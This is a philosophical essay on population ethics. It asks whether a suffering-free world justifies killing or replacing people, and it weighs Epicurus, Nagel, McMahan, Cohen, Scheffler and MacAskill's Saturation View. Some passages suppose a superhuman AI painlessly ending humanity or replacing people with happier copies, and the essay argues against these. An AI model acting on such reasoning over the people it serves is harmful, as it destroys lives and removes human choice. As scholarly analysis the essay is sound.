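
One reason is that killing wrongs the people who die, whatever the world is like afterwards. A person can think that suffering is the worst thing there is and still think that nobody may murder to prevent it, just as a doctor who hates disease may not kill one patient to cure five. This position is no longer pure negative utilitarianism, but it is more natural than it may sound to philosophers. It also answers Smart, because someone who holds it can agree that using the weapon would be wicked.

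Negative utilitarians who recognise no such limit still have practical reasons not to try to end humanity. Nearly everyone else wants humanity to survive, so a group willing to override that wish would lose all its influence over things it could improve, such as factory farms. It would also lead other people to see concern about suffering as dangerous. Knutsson thinks that traditional and negative utilitarians both have strong reasons to compromise with people who have other values, since this makes it more likely that each will get at least what matters most to them. Metzinger expects that humans would immediately declare war on a machine that tried to act on his scenario, and a war would be unlikely to reduce suffering.

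Knutsson also describes a more unusual argument, which depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. In a very large universe there may be many agents who reason as you do but have different values. If you decide to kill for your values, that is some evidence that they will decide to kill for theirs. You would then have to expect that powerful agents across the universe often do things you consider terrible, and the harm from this might outweigh anything you achieved.

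The view that only suffering counts might also be wrong. Suppose someone is 55% sure of it and 45% sure that happiness counts equally. If the present world contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, an empty world would be better by 40 on the first view and worse by 60 on the second. Weighted by her confidence, the gain is 22 and the loss is 27, so she should want the world to continue even though she thinks it is probably bad. Not everyone agrees that units can be compared across moral theories like this. She also has good reason to suspect a mistake in any argument for killing everybody. If people live on and later become convinced that life is bad, they can still stop having children, but if everybody is killed by mistake, nobody can reverse it.

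Strategic concerns and doubt are less secure reasons for refusing to kill everyone than a belief that killing is wrong. Someone who refused only because it would damage a movement's reputation would need a new reason if nobody were left to disapprove. This is why critics find negative utilitarians' reassurances uncomfortable, and why negative utilitarians who reject such killing would do better to reject it as wrong in itself.

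Finally, an empty Earth might not stay empty of suffering. Knutsson notes that creatures who can suffer could evolve again, and that a later civilisation might spread suffering through space, whereas an extinct humanity could not. He leaves open which of these matters more. A superhuman AI that stayed behind to stop sentient life from returning might solve the problem, provided that it felt nothing itself. But the main reason to prefer an empty world to a happy one was that nobody could rely on the happy one to stay free of suffering. An AI able to watch over a whole planet for millions of years might also be able to protect its inhabitants from suffering. That would be harder, since it would have to understand what billions of creatures feel, while an AI guarding an empty planet would only have to detect life.

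## What is lost when existing lives are ended or replaced?

An AI that killed everyone instantly and painlessly would cause no suffering, so anyone who objects to the killing must point to some other loss. The obvious one is the rest of the victims' lives. Some philosophers deny that this is a loss to the victims. Others accept that it is, but their theories imply that new and equally happy people would make up for it.

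### Does death harm the person who dies?

Epicurus thought that people lose nothing by being dead, though dying may hurt. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he argued that everything good or bad for us consists in sensation, which ends at death. We never exist at the same time as our own death, so there is no moment at which being dead makes us worse off. His Roman follower Lucretius added that since nobody minds the ages before their birth, nobody should mind the ages after their death.

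Thomas Nagel gave the standard reply in *Death* (1970), arguing that missing something good can be a misfortune even for someone who doesn't feel it. He imagines an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. The man doesn't mind his condition, but his friends are right to think that something terrible has happened to him. On this deprivation account, a death is bad for someone to the extent that he would otherwise have had more good than bad ahead of him. Nagel answered Lucretius that a man could have had the years after his death, whereas anyone born much earlier would have been somebody else.

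The deprivation account leaves it unclear when death harms the person who dies. Its defenders can reply that the account compares a shorter life with a longer one, and that this comparison need not be tied to a particular time.

The plain deprivation account also implies that the worst time to die is at birth, when a person has the most to lose. Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), thinks it is worse for a woman to die at 20 than for a baby to die at a day old. He therefore gives future years less weight when the individual now has a weaker psychological connection to the person who would live them. Memories, plans and character provide this connection, and a newborn has almost none. McMahan also imagines a 20-year-old with a fatal disease, whose only cure would give her sixty more happy years but erase her memory and completely change her character. On the plain deprivation account,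 taking the cure is far better than dying, but many people would feel that it was not much better.

### Thirty good years and two bad ones

Suppose a painless death deprives someone of 30 good years but also spares her the 2 years of severe suffering that would have followed. If each good year is worth +1 and each bad year −5, the 32 years are worth 30 − 10 = 20. The table shows what each account implies about this death and about a later one that removes only the 2 bad years. The weights of 0.8 for an adult and 0.1 for a newborn are assumptions, because McMahan gives no figures for his weighting.

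| Account | Death removes 30 good years and 2 bad | Death removes only the 2 bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurus | 0 | 0 |
| Deprivation | −20 | +10 |
| McMahan, adult | −16 | +8 |
| McMahan, newborn | −2 | +1 |
| Counting only suffering | +10 | +10 |

Someone who counts only suffering has to regard the two deaths as equally good, because the 30 happy years don't count.

Epicurus's argument about death doesn't help defend that conclusion. If being dead can't make a woman worse off, it can't make her better off either, so a painless death wouldn't benefit her even if she were in agony. Someone might reply that her death would still improve the world. But the absence of the 30 good years she would otherwise have had could equally make the world worse without harming her. Counting the absence of suffering but not the absence of good years requires a further argument, such as Benatar's asymmetry.

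McMahan's account is less plausible when the bad years come first. Suppose a newborn faces 2 bad years followed by 30 good ones, and each bad year is five times as bad as a good year is good. If the newborn's connection to the bad years has a weight of 0.3 and its connection to the good years 0.05, the bad years count for 3 and the good ones for only 1.5, so a painless death would be in the baby's present interest. Yet a doctor who could give a baby 30 good years after 2 hard ones should surely do it. McMahan can reply that the child's later interests also matter. That is sensible, but it brings him much closer to the plain deprivation account, which seems the better guide when a mind develops gradually.

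### Replaceable beings

On the total view, if a death deprives its victim of 20 units of welfare, creating a new person who will have 20 units makes up for the loss exactly. The deprivation account measures the victim's loss but leaves open whether a benefit to someone else can cancel it.

Peter Singer discussed this problem in connection with meat. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen had joked that the pig has a greater interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would be no pigs. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer accepted a limited version of this argument. If an animal has a pleasant life, dies painlessly and has no conception of its own future, a farmer who replaces it with an equally happy one may have done nothing wrong. The argument does not justify factory farming, which gives animals bad lives. Singer also denied that persons are replaceable in this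 way. He used "persons" to mean beings, human or not, who are aware of themselves as existing over time and can want to go on living.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1980 that satisfied wants are as replaceable as pleasures. If satisfied wants simply add up, killing a woman who wants to live could be offset by creating another who wants to live and does. Singer then tried counting an unsatisfied want as a minus and a satisfied one as zero, so that satisfying one woman's wants can't make up for frustrating another's. But this is close to Fehige's view of preferences, and it implies that even the happiest new life is worth at most zero.

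Singer later adopted hedonism, which gives no independent weight to a wish to go on living. This makes persons replaceable in principle too, and the main reason not to kill them becomes the fear and grief that killing causes. An AI that killed everyone at once without warning would cause no fear or grief.

The American philosopher Tom Regan argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that utilitarians treat living beings as cups in which only the sweet or bitter liquid has value, so that breaking one does no harm if someone fills another. A utilitarian can answer that he cares about happiness because he cares about the people who are happy, and that he would mourn each victim separately, as a mother who can save only one of her twins mourns the other. This makes him less cold, but he would still replace everyone, even though it would sadden him.

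### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, rejected the idea that valuable things matter only for the amount of value in them. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even if something more valuable could replace it. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. We can value it as the particular valuable thing it is, or for its special relation to us, as a woman may value her old wedding dress.

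Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate particular value with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the statue were made of a unique material, and Michelangelo could destroy it and use the material to make an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. Cohen would keep *David*. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, gives the older example of Job, whose children die when God lets Satan ruin him, and who later has ten more. Job has reason to regret losing his first children, however splendid the later ones are.

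The bias has limits. As Pugh and colleagues explain, Cohen would accept a replacement that was sufficiently better, though he thought people should still lament what they had lost. He also held that justice always takes priority over conservation. He didn't say how much better a replacement must be, and Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect that of him. So his principle counts against replacing people with slightly happier ones, but it is unclear whether it would rule out replacing them with people a hundred times happier.

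Several philosophers have looked for a less mysterious explanation of Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of them by treating historical significance as valuable. Pugh and colleagues also think history is important. Fewer people would object to Michelangelo turning a newly finished *Eve* into something better than to his destroying *David*. But a day-old baby has no more history than the new *Eve*, and hardly anyone would accept replacing the baby with a happier one.

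*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) bases the reason for keeping existing things on the pain of severing people's attachments to them. This works well for possessions such as wedding dresses, but it gives no reason against an AI killing everyone at once, since nobody would be left to miss anybody. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) bases the reason for keeping a thing on certain of its own properties, or on the value that depends on them. This suits people better, because the reason to keep a baby alive is surely something about the baby.

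### Wanting things to last

Samuel Scheffler links valuing something to wanting it to last. If a man claimed to value his friendships but saw no reason to keep them going, for example, we would doubt that he valued them.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile. Everyone now alive would live out a normal life, but Scheffler expects that many would lose interest in cancer research, and perhaps in art and scholarship too. He concludes that people's confidence in the value of what they do depends heavily on whether strangers will be born after them.

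Scheffler's argument gives a reason to keep humanity and its practices going, but it gives a weaker reason than Cohen's does to keep particular people. If happier successors went on singing and doing physics, and remembered the people who had lived before them, much of what Scheffler cares about would last, though the old friendships would be over.

### The charge of status quo bias

Cohen and Scheffler both give weight to what happens to exist, and people are prone to do this when they shouldn't. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers, some with a much more reliable supply than others, chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply and 58% of those with an unreliable one chose the combination they already had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group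 had.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to catch this bias. Anyone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity has to explain why the present amount is about right, since most possible amounts are not. Bostrom and Ord apply the test mainly to human intelligence. They accept several explanations as good, for example that evolution has already found the best level, or that the disadvantages of any change would outweigh the benefits.

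Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test. In it, a poison in the water will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than before. Bostrom and Ord argue that if nobody would put the poison back, the extra intelligence is probably good, and the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison.

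Suppose that everyone has a welfare of 60 and a superhuman AI offers to replace them painlessly with people at 66. Cohen would refuse, and he would also refuse replacements at 54. He can explain both refusals, because he objects to destroying the existing people. His refusals don't show that he thinks 60 is exactly right, since he would be delighted if the same people rose to 66. Bostrom and Ord also designed their reversal test for quantities that vary continuously, and who exists isn't such a quantity.

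The double reversal test would be misleading here. Once the AI has replaced everyone, no decent person would kill the successors to bring the originals back. By the reasoning about the poisoned water, this refusal suggests that the replacement was a good idea. But Cohen's principle gives a different reason for refusing, which is that the successors now exist and are the people to protect.

Nebel defends favouring whichever population already exists, though this may seem incoherent because the preference would reverse if the other population existed instead. He argues that a person doesn't hold both preferences at the same time, and that each can respond to a real reason that depends on what exists. He accepts that Cohen's conservatism supports a status quo bias, but argues that the bias is sometimes rational.

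Favoring what already exists is rational only where there is something valuable to keep. If a genie could make everyone in Britain drive on the right overnight, with no accidents and no cost for new road signs, the present custom would hardly be a reason to refuse. Nebel adds that harm and injustice have no value to conserve, and warns that people may use the principle to excuse merely preferring what they are used to. Someone who says that human life contains the right amount of pain should therefore be willing to say whether they would add more.

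### Happier successors

Most people who hope for happier successors don't want to kill anyone. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, quotes Tännsjö's view that our deaths are useful because they make room for new generations, who see the world with fresh eyes and can enjoy it more than we can when old and tired. That is a fair description of ageing, but superhuman medicine might cure it. If a woman of 200 were as curious and energetic as she was at 20, there would be much less to gain from replacing her.

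Pugh and colleagues think Cohen's principle favours extending and improving existing lives over creating new generations. Suppose there were enough food to support one person for 800 years or ten people, one after another, for 80 years each. If every year was equally good, someone who cared only about total welfare would have no preference between the two. Cohen would have a reason to keep the first person alive. Taken alone, though, his principle could lead to a crowded world with almost no children, and Scheffler's imagined infertile world suggests how much people would miss them.

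A person might also be replaced without dying. If an AI gave someone permanent bliss along with new memories and a new character, she would be in much the same position as McMahan's patient. Bostrom and Ord reply that children also change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. But children usually change gradually, and each year's plans and memories lead into the next.

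Pugh and colleagues distinguish improving something from replacing it. In one of their examples, a man takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage. He changes himself to keep something he values. They compare this change to those at All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, which is still All Souls after installing plumbing and electricity. It would be less clearly the same place if someone turned the chapel into a gym. On this view, Pearce could cure a man's depression without replacing him, provided the man still cared about roughly the same people and projects afterward.

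### Redesigned and vanishing species

A superhuman AI could phase out a species by giving every member contraceptives. No animal would die early, so the deprivation account gives no reason to object. Cohen's principle might, because a species, like a culture or a university, can be a valuable existing thing.

This view gives little reason to keep a breed of chicken that grows so fast its legs hurt. People created the breed recently, and its distinctive traits are largely the ones that harm it. Gazelles are different. If an AI altered them so that they still grazed and ran from lions but felt no terror, that would be like installing plumbing at All Souls, but replacing them with contented robots would destroy the species to make room for something else.

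The hardest cases are species whose way of life involves mass death. An AI might redesign cod to lay a few eggs and look after the young, but after enough changes the fish would no longer be cod. There may be reason to regret that. But the young fish that starve gain nothing from belonging to an old and remarkable species, so if they can suffer, it is hard to see why they should go on suffering to preserve it.

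Cohen was more protective of human nature. Pugh and colleagues quote him saying that he "would not want to eliminate all of our bad features", even if genetic engineering could remove envy. He guessed that such faults help make humans the particular creatures we cherish. That is plausible for envy, which affects much of how people live together, but much less plausible for Alzheimer's disease, which destroys the memories and character that make someone a particular person.

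### Lives of severe suffering

Pugh and colleagues describe a family who could put down Jessie, their old, arthritic dog, and accept a livelier puppy. Cohen would have them keep Jessie. The decision might change if she were blind, deaf and in pain, but the good reason for putting her down would then be her own pain, which would apply even without the puppy.

The prospect of a cure can reverse the case for a painless death. If an animal has 2 bad years ahead and nothing afterwards, a painless death spares it 10 units of suffering. If an AI will develop a cure at the end of those 2 years and 30 good years will follow, the same death deprives it of a net 20 units of well-being. So the people who most confidently expect superhuman medicine have the most reason to keep suffering creatures alive and relieve their pain in the meantime. But forecasts can be wrong, and nobody should make a patient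 endure agony because of one. The patient may reasonably decide that 2 years is too long to wait.

### Rescue from disease and ageing

If a painless killing by an AI is bad because the victim loses good years, a death from cancer is bad for the same reason. Anyone who uses Nagel's account to condemn Smart's world-exploding ruler has to apply it to ordinary deaths too. Pugh and colleagues describe Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting things he hadn't done. Edward takes a drug that stops him ageing and adds 30 years to his life. Pugh and colleagues argue that this conserves existing value, much as masons conserve an old building by replacing its worn stones.

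Bostrom and Ord also doubt that a life of about seventy years is special, since most people in most of history lived for less than 40. The reversal test can be awkward for opponents of longer lives. Bostrom and Ord report that the US President's Council on Bioethics raised many worries about extending the human lifespan but said that it wouldn't favour shortening it either. The Council never explained why both changes would be for the worse.

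Scheffler thinks that much of what we value depends on having limited time and on passing through stages of life that we can't repeat. This is an argument against living forever, not against living much longer. A woman who expected to live for 1,400 years would still die eventually, and she would still have to choose what to do first.

On McMahan's account, such a long life is worth less to the person offered it today. Suppose her connection to her future self halves every 50 years. In Bostrom's life-year model, 1,400 expected years would then be worth about 69 to her now, and 40 expected years about 26. The highest risk of death she should accept to get the longer life would fall from 97% to about 62%. That is still very high, but it accounts only for her own interest in living longer.

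Someone who cares about what already exists may also value things that would outlast her. Without superhuman AI, everyone now alive will probably die within about a century, but their languages, their cities and humanity itself might last for thousands of years. A failed launch could destroy all of these along with the people. She therefore has strong reasons both to want a cure for ageing and not to risk everything else to get it.

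## Would a uniform world without suffering be worth less than a varied one?

A world could lose nearly all its variety without anyone dying early. Suppose a superhuman AI lets everyone now alive enjoy a long and happy life, and afterwards creates only copies of one new mind that is happier still. Many people would think something had gone wrong, even though nothing in this world suffers.

Some philosophers think a monoculture, meaning a population of near-identical copies, would be a poor future even if every life in it were wonderful. Others suspect that people think this only because they would be bored there themselves.

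### Why maximising happiness produces copies

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of energy to spend on conscious digital minds, assuming such minds are possible. The best design yields 10 units of happiness per unit of energy, and the runner-up, a very different sort of mind, yields 9.9. Spending all the energy on the best design gives 10,000 units of happiness, while dividing it equally between the two gives 9,950. On the total view, the second kind of mind should never exist. People who dislike this result call it "tiling the universe with hedonium". Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

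If several designs are equally good and none is better, the total view allows a mixture of them but gives no reason to prefer a mixture. If people can only be really happy among others unlike themselves, the best thing to copy is a whole community. A reader who made this point to the philosopher William MacAskill thought that endless copies of an improved Earth would be much less disturbing than endless copies of one person, which seems right.

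People who care only about suffering have no reason to seek the most efficient happy mind. They might still prefer a uniform world for safety, because it is easier to make sure that one design of mind never suffers than to check a million designs.

### The painter, the gardener and the mathematician

MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thinks the problem goes well beyond the total view. His essay, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), comes out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. (Forethought is a research group.) It compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two people are alike, whereas in Homogeneity everyone is a copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety better, but two principles that nearly all theories of population accept together imply the opposite:

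- Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first and nobody is worse off, the first world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

In a world of three people, a painter has a welfare level of 98, a gardener 99 and a mathematician 100. Raising the painter and the gardener to 100 without otherwise changing them makes the world better by the Pareto principle, because it benefits some people and harms no one. A world with three copies of the mathematician also has three people at 100, so it is as good as the improved world by the principle of anonymity, which holds that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level. Three mathematicians are therefore better than the original trio. Theories that add up welfare, average it or favour equality all give the same ranking.

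Rejecting anonymity is enough to defend a preference for the trio in this case, but not if the painter could become a second mathematician, remain the same person and rise from 98 to 100. Pareto alone then implies that the change is better. MacAskill therefore accepts both principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

### How the Saturation View works

On the Saturation View, an experience adds less value the more there already are that closely resemble it. MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience sends current to a small light above its place on the wheel and to the lights nearby. The first few experiences in one part of the wheel make it much brighter, but later ones add less and less, and no part can exceed a certain brightness. The total light on the wheel represents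 the value of the world.

In the formal version, each experience has a type t and a welfare level u. The good experiences in a world give every point s on the wheel an intensity

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) × σ(tᵢ, s).

Here f turns welfare into intensity, with f(0) = 0, and in the simplest case f(u) = u. The factor σ is 1 at the experience's own type, shrinks as types become less similar, and is 0 beyond a limited distance. Bad experiences produce a separate intensity I⁻(s) in the same way. The value of the world is then

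V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

The curve φ starts at 0 and flattens out as it approaches 1, so near-duplicates add less and less value. C(s) is the most value available at each point s, and μ measures the size of each region of the wheel. Since C adds up to a finite total, there is a limit to how good any world can be. Forethought includes a toy version with nine cells, in which a world with only one type of experience always scores below 6, while a varied one can approach 9.

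A simpler illustration, which isn't MacAskill's, leaves out the overlap between kinds of life. Suppose w units of happiness in one kind of life have a value of 100(1 − e^(−w/100)), so no kind can be worth more than 100.

| World | Total view | Illustrative value with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| 220 units in one kind of life | 220 | 89 |
| 100 units in each of two kinds | 200 | 126 |
| 2.2 units in one kind | 2.2 | 2.18 |
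| 1 unit in each of two kinds | 2 | 1.99 |

Variety makes up for having 20 fewer units of happiness in the large worlds but not in the small ones, because nothing in the small worlds has been repeated often enough to matter. MacAskill wants his theory to match the total view in ordinary cases and differ from it only when there are enormous numbers of near-copies.

That makes his view milder than some earlier ones. *Replication Ethics* (2017) held that identical lives have no independent value, and warned that well-meaning researchers might build an AI that packs as many emulated human lives as possible into the universe. In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a second copy of a blissful life is worth almost as much as the first, so his view barely reduces the value of identical twins' lives. He also rejects the idea that exact copies count for nothing while slightly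 altered ones count in full. An AI that believed this could make every copy count in full by changing the colour of a background object in each one's life.

### Better for whom?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is better. In a comment on Forethought's summary of the theory, he points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. The painter who drops from 100 to 98 gets nothing in return, because by assumption the variety doesn't benefit her or anyone else. Thornley quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?" and not how interesting it is to look at.

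MacAskill answers that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what benefits each person. Anyone who thinks art, knowledge or wild nature matters in itself has to make claims of this kind. Nobody feels a sum of happiness either, or the equality between two people who never meet. Critics can reply that a sum at least counts only what somebody feels, whereas the Saturation View gives one person's joy less value because a stranger's joy is similar.

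In his other argument, MacAskill says that most people, if offered an immensely long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over the single best one repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He asks why, if variety matters within a life, it wouldn't also matter across lives.

One reason is that people may not be able to take the guarantee seriously. A reader of *The Saturation View* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that repetition is normally tedious, so people mark the uniform life down for tedium even when told that its welfare score already accounts for it. A reader discussing *The Saturation View* on the website LessWrong would choose the better of two experiences every time if he did not remember having had it before. For example, a great film would be as good on the twentieth viewing as on the first if you had forgotten the earlier viewings.

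People also care about the shape of their own lives. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, observes that the value of something like having a child may depend on whether a person has already achieved a similar good. That makes sense within one life, because the same person has both children, but nobody lives everyone's lives one after another. MacAskill replies that the boundaries between persons are not morally deep, and that, poetically speaking, we may all be living one life. People who give suffering priority should hesitate to agree. If all lives were one life, a stranger's agony would be like a bad afternoon in a long and happy life, and Popper's objection to outweighing one man's pain with another's pleasure would no longer apply.

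Boredom doesn't fully explain why a uniform world seems worse. MacAskill imagines a moment more wonderful than anything in human history, which never happens because the same resources could always produce a slightly better one. That seems like a loss, even though nobody exists to miss it. He compares it to Michelangelo's *David*, which matters more than the thousandth replica. The sense of loss is weaker when the life being repeated is itself varied. Someone who has loved, painted, raced, studied and grown old among friends has already had many of the experiences a varied world offers. A universe of such people would mainly lack specialists, such as a monk who paints one subject all his life.

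### Does the thousandth torture matter less?

If near-identical joys count for less and less, perhaps near-identical agonies do too. Forethought calls this the strongest argument against the theory.

If the illustrative formula also applies to suffering, and the world already contains 1,000 units of one kind of torture, another 1,000 units would lower the world's value by about 0.005. A person who gained 0.01 units of pleasure from tasting a new kind of sweet would raise it by 0.01. Adding both would therefore make the world better. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. The new victims are in exactly as much pain as the earlier ones, and knowing that others have been through the same thing does not comfort them.

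Animals on factory farms might be the first whose suffering counts for less under this reasoning, since billions of chickens lead nearly the same life. MacAskill would say that the effect begins only with astronomical numbers of near-copies, but nobody knows how many that is, and he admits that the difficulty remains in principle.

MacAskill could instead let the value of happiness level off but count every unit of suffering in full, so that the thousandth torture matters as much as the first. But if only happiness has a ceiling, enough suffering would outweigh the best possible future. MacAskill dislikes this because even a tiny chance of vast suffering could then outweigh a nearly certain utopia. It also troubles him that enough barely bad lives could outweigh any number of blissful ones. Someone who already gives suffering priority would probably see only the implication about barely bad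 lives as a serious problem.

A related dispute is whether a varied hell is worse than a uniform one. MacAskill weakly feels that a million different tortures are worse than the same terrible torture repeated a million times, but says his theory doesn't depend on this because it could treat all suffering as a single kind. That would settle the dispute, but added suffering could still count for too little. If the badness of that single kind can level off as suffering increases, one victim's agony counts for less because of everyone else's pain, however different that pain is.

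### Lives in other galaxies

On the Saturation View, the value of a life also depends on lives that have nothing to do with it. By the illustrative formula, 100 units of happiness in a new kind of life are worth 63. If a distant galaxy already holds 500 units of happiness in that kind of life, the same 100 units are worth only 0.4. People deciding whether to create that life would need information about the galaxy that they will never have.

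Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection because, on some theories, the value of having a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears use a form of it against a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation. One of the three is MacAskill's collaborator, who therefore takes the objection seriously against someone else's theory.

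MacAskill replies that each experience lights only a tiny part of the wheel, so Egyptians and aliens are irrelevant unless they were very similar to the people we might create. If trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to prefer something new. Both points help answer the objection when the numbers are small. But much of the theory's appeal comes from how it handles enormous populations, so its critics may judge it on those cases too.

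Tarsney and Thomas (2024) explain that whether a theory adds up lives separately can decide how it weighs humanity's long-term survival against improving present lives. An earlier version of their paper, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), estimates how many lives our choices don't affect. Even counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and giving mice much less weight than people, the total is more than a thousand times the present human population. Few of those mammals were much like us, but they were similar to the mammals alive now. So on a version of the view where each additional instance of similar suffering adds less badness, a mouse's pain today might count for less because so many mice have suffered over the past 66 million years.

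In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every kind of experience may already exist in unlimited quantity, and no good deed could make the world better. MacAskill suggests using infinitely small numbers, so that one more happy life still counts as a tiny improvement. But ending a famine would then also be an infinitely small improvement, so this does little to solve the problem. The total view has a similar problem, because adding a finite amount to an infinite sum leaves it unchanged, but on that view the people fed are at least better off, and their welfare counts as much as anyone's.

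### Many kinds of neutral life

The Saturation View gives no reason to prefer a varied neutral world to a uniform one. On this theory, variety affects how much welfare counts, but a neutral world has no welfare. Since f(0) = 0, an experience that is neither good nor bad adds no value, so a million kinds of neutral life add up to zero, as do a million copies of one kind or an empty world.

A world slightly above neutral would be worth little more on MacAskill's view. He assumes that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the wheel, however many there are, so a vast number of them can't outweigh a flourishing population. He argues that creative insight, for example, doesn't come in a barely pleasant form. Critics call this assumption ad hoc, since there may be as many ways to be mildly content as to be ecstatic. MacAskill partly concedes this, in that he is willing to choose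 the shape of the wheel so that the theory gives plausible answers.

Variety could instead have value apart from welfare, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). He asks readers what they would hope exists, for its own sake, on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that humans will never see or visit. He expects them to prefer life to bare rock, reefs and forests to microbes alone, and beings who joke, play games and disagree about ethics to beings who all think alike. He doesn't think the value lies in how beautiful the planet would look, because it could have that value even if nobody saw it.

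Suppose nothing on the planet feels pleasure or pain. Someone who shares Schwitzgebel's hopes still has a reason to prefer this planet to a lifeless one, and to prefer many species and cultures to one. On this view, unlike MacAskill's, a populated neutral world can be better than an empty one. This might explain why people in Caviola's experiments thought that adding a neutral person slightly improved an empty world but hardly affected a crowded one. Perhaps they valued the first life of its kind, though they may just have disliked emptiness.

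A neutral world would have less variety than it seems. Its inhabitants might speak a thousand languages, yet none could fall in love or enjoy a joke, because those experiences aren't neutral. They could disagree about ethics, but it is hard to see what they would be passionate about.

Schwitzgebel admits that he has no argument against someone who would prefer the rock. People who give priority to reducing suffering may well prefer it, because life like Earth's would include parasites and starvation. They could ask whether he would still hope for the foxes if he had to watch one starve. His best answer is to hope for foxes that don't starve, which preserves his case for variety but gives no reason to want suffering.

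### Variety as a means

Much of the case for variety is that it is useful, whether or not it is good in itself. Schwitzgebel mentions a draft by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, who argue that a society does better when its members care intensely about different things, so that some cure cancer while others protest against unjust governments. A few people with strange moral ideas also turn out to be right, as the first campaigners against slavery did.

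Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* goes further and rejects MacAskill's project altogether. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people find out which lives are worth living only through "experiments in living". On this view, nobody can draw the colour wheel in advance, because the people whose experience would fill it in haven't lived yet. That is a good reason to distrust any AI that claims to have identified the best life. But it doesn't show that comparing futures is hopeless, and Cosmos Institute itself says some are much better than others.

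Variety also protects against shared weaknesses. In the 1840s most poor people in Ireland depended on one kind of potato, and a single disease ruined the crop. A population of copied minds would share every flaw, including any error about whether they were happy. Suppose each design has an independent 10% chance of feeling nothing. A world of one design then has a 10% chance of being worthless. For a world with equal numbers of ten designs, the chance is one in ten billion. The expected sum of happiness is the same in both, so on the total view, spreading the risk adds no value unless people can later discover which designs work and make more of them.

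These practical reasons might weaken as a superhuman AI learned more. Once it knew which minds were happy and how to keep them safe, under the total view it should stop experimenting and copy those minds. Anyone who still objected would have to believe that variety matters for its own sake.

### How much suffering could variety justify?

Removing suffering doesn't by itself make a world uniform. The descendants Pearce imagines could differ as much as people do now. The pressure towards copies comes from trying to get the most happiness from limited resources. So the objection to monoculture is mainly an objection to that aim and gives no general reason to keep suffering.

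Some critics fear that a civilisation that prized variety would seek out ever wider swings of feeling. The Saturation View doesn't reward this directly, because it doesn't treat how good an experience feels as part of its type, and it subtracts bad experiences. But MacAskill prefers to count experiences separately instead of whole lives, and he accepts that enough lives of great joy and nearly equal suffering could then be better than a smaller number of marvellous ones. His theory also encourages exploring new kinds of mind. He says a joyful future full of varied human-like beings would achieve only a small fraction of what is possible if it left out alien and artificial minds. But building minds unlike any that exist could easily create one that suffers without anybody noticing.

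The illustrative formula gives a rough idea of how much suffering it might be worth accepting for the sake of variety. Under this formula, the world with two kinds of life is worth about 37 units more than the uniform one. If each unit of suffering cancels one unit of value, the varied world is still better as long as the second kind of life adds less than about 37 units of suffering. If suffering has three times that weight, the limit is about 12, and for someone who counts only suffering, it is zero.

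Even 37 is too high if there is a painless alternative. Suppose the second kind of life has 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, but could be replaced by a third kind with 70 units of happiness and no suffering. On the total view, both worlds are worth 170. With saturation, the painful one is worth 96 and the painless one 114, because the 30 units of lost happiness were mostly repetition, while all 30 units of suffering count. If there are trillions of trillions of possible kinds of experience, as MacAskill supposes, a civilisation could keep adding painless ones for a very long time before it needed any painful ones.

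A few valuable kinds of life may be impossible without some pain, and adults who want to live them could accept that pain for themselves. But a gazelle can't agree to be eaten for the sake of a more varied planet, and a mind that somebody builds just to see what it is like can't agree to suffer for that purpose either.

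## What would be lost if a neutral state became permanent?

A uniform world could later become varied, and a neutral world could later become happy, unless something prevented the change. If a neutral century were followed by a million years of flourishing, people would lose about one century of happiness in ten thousand, but they would lose all of that happiness if the neutral state never ended.

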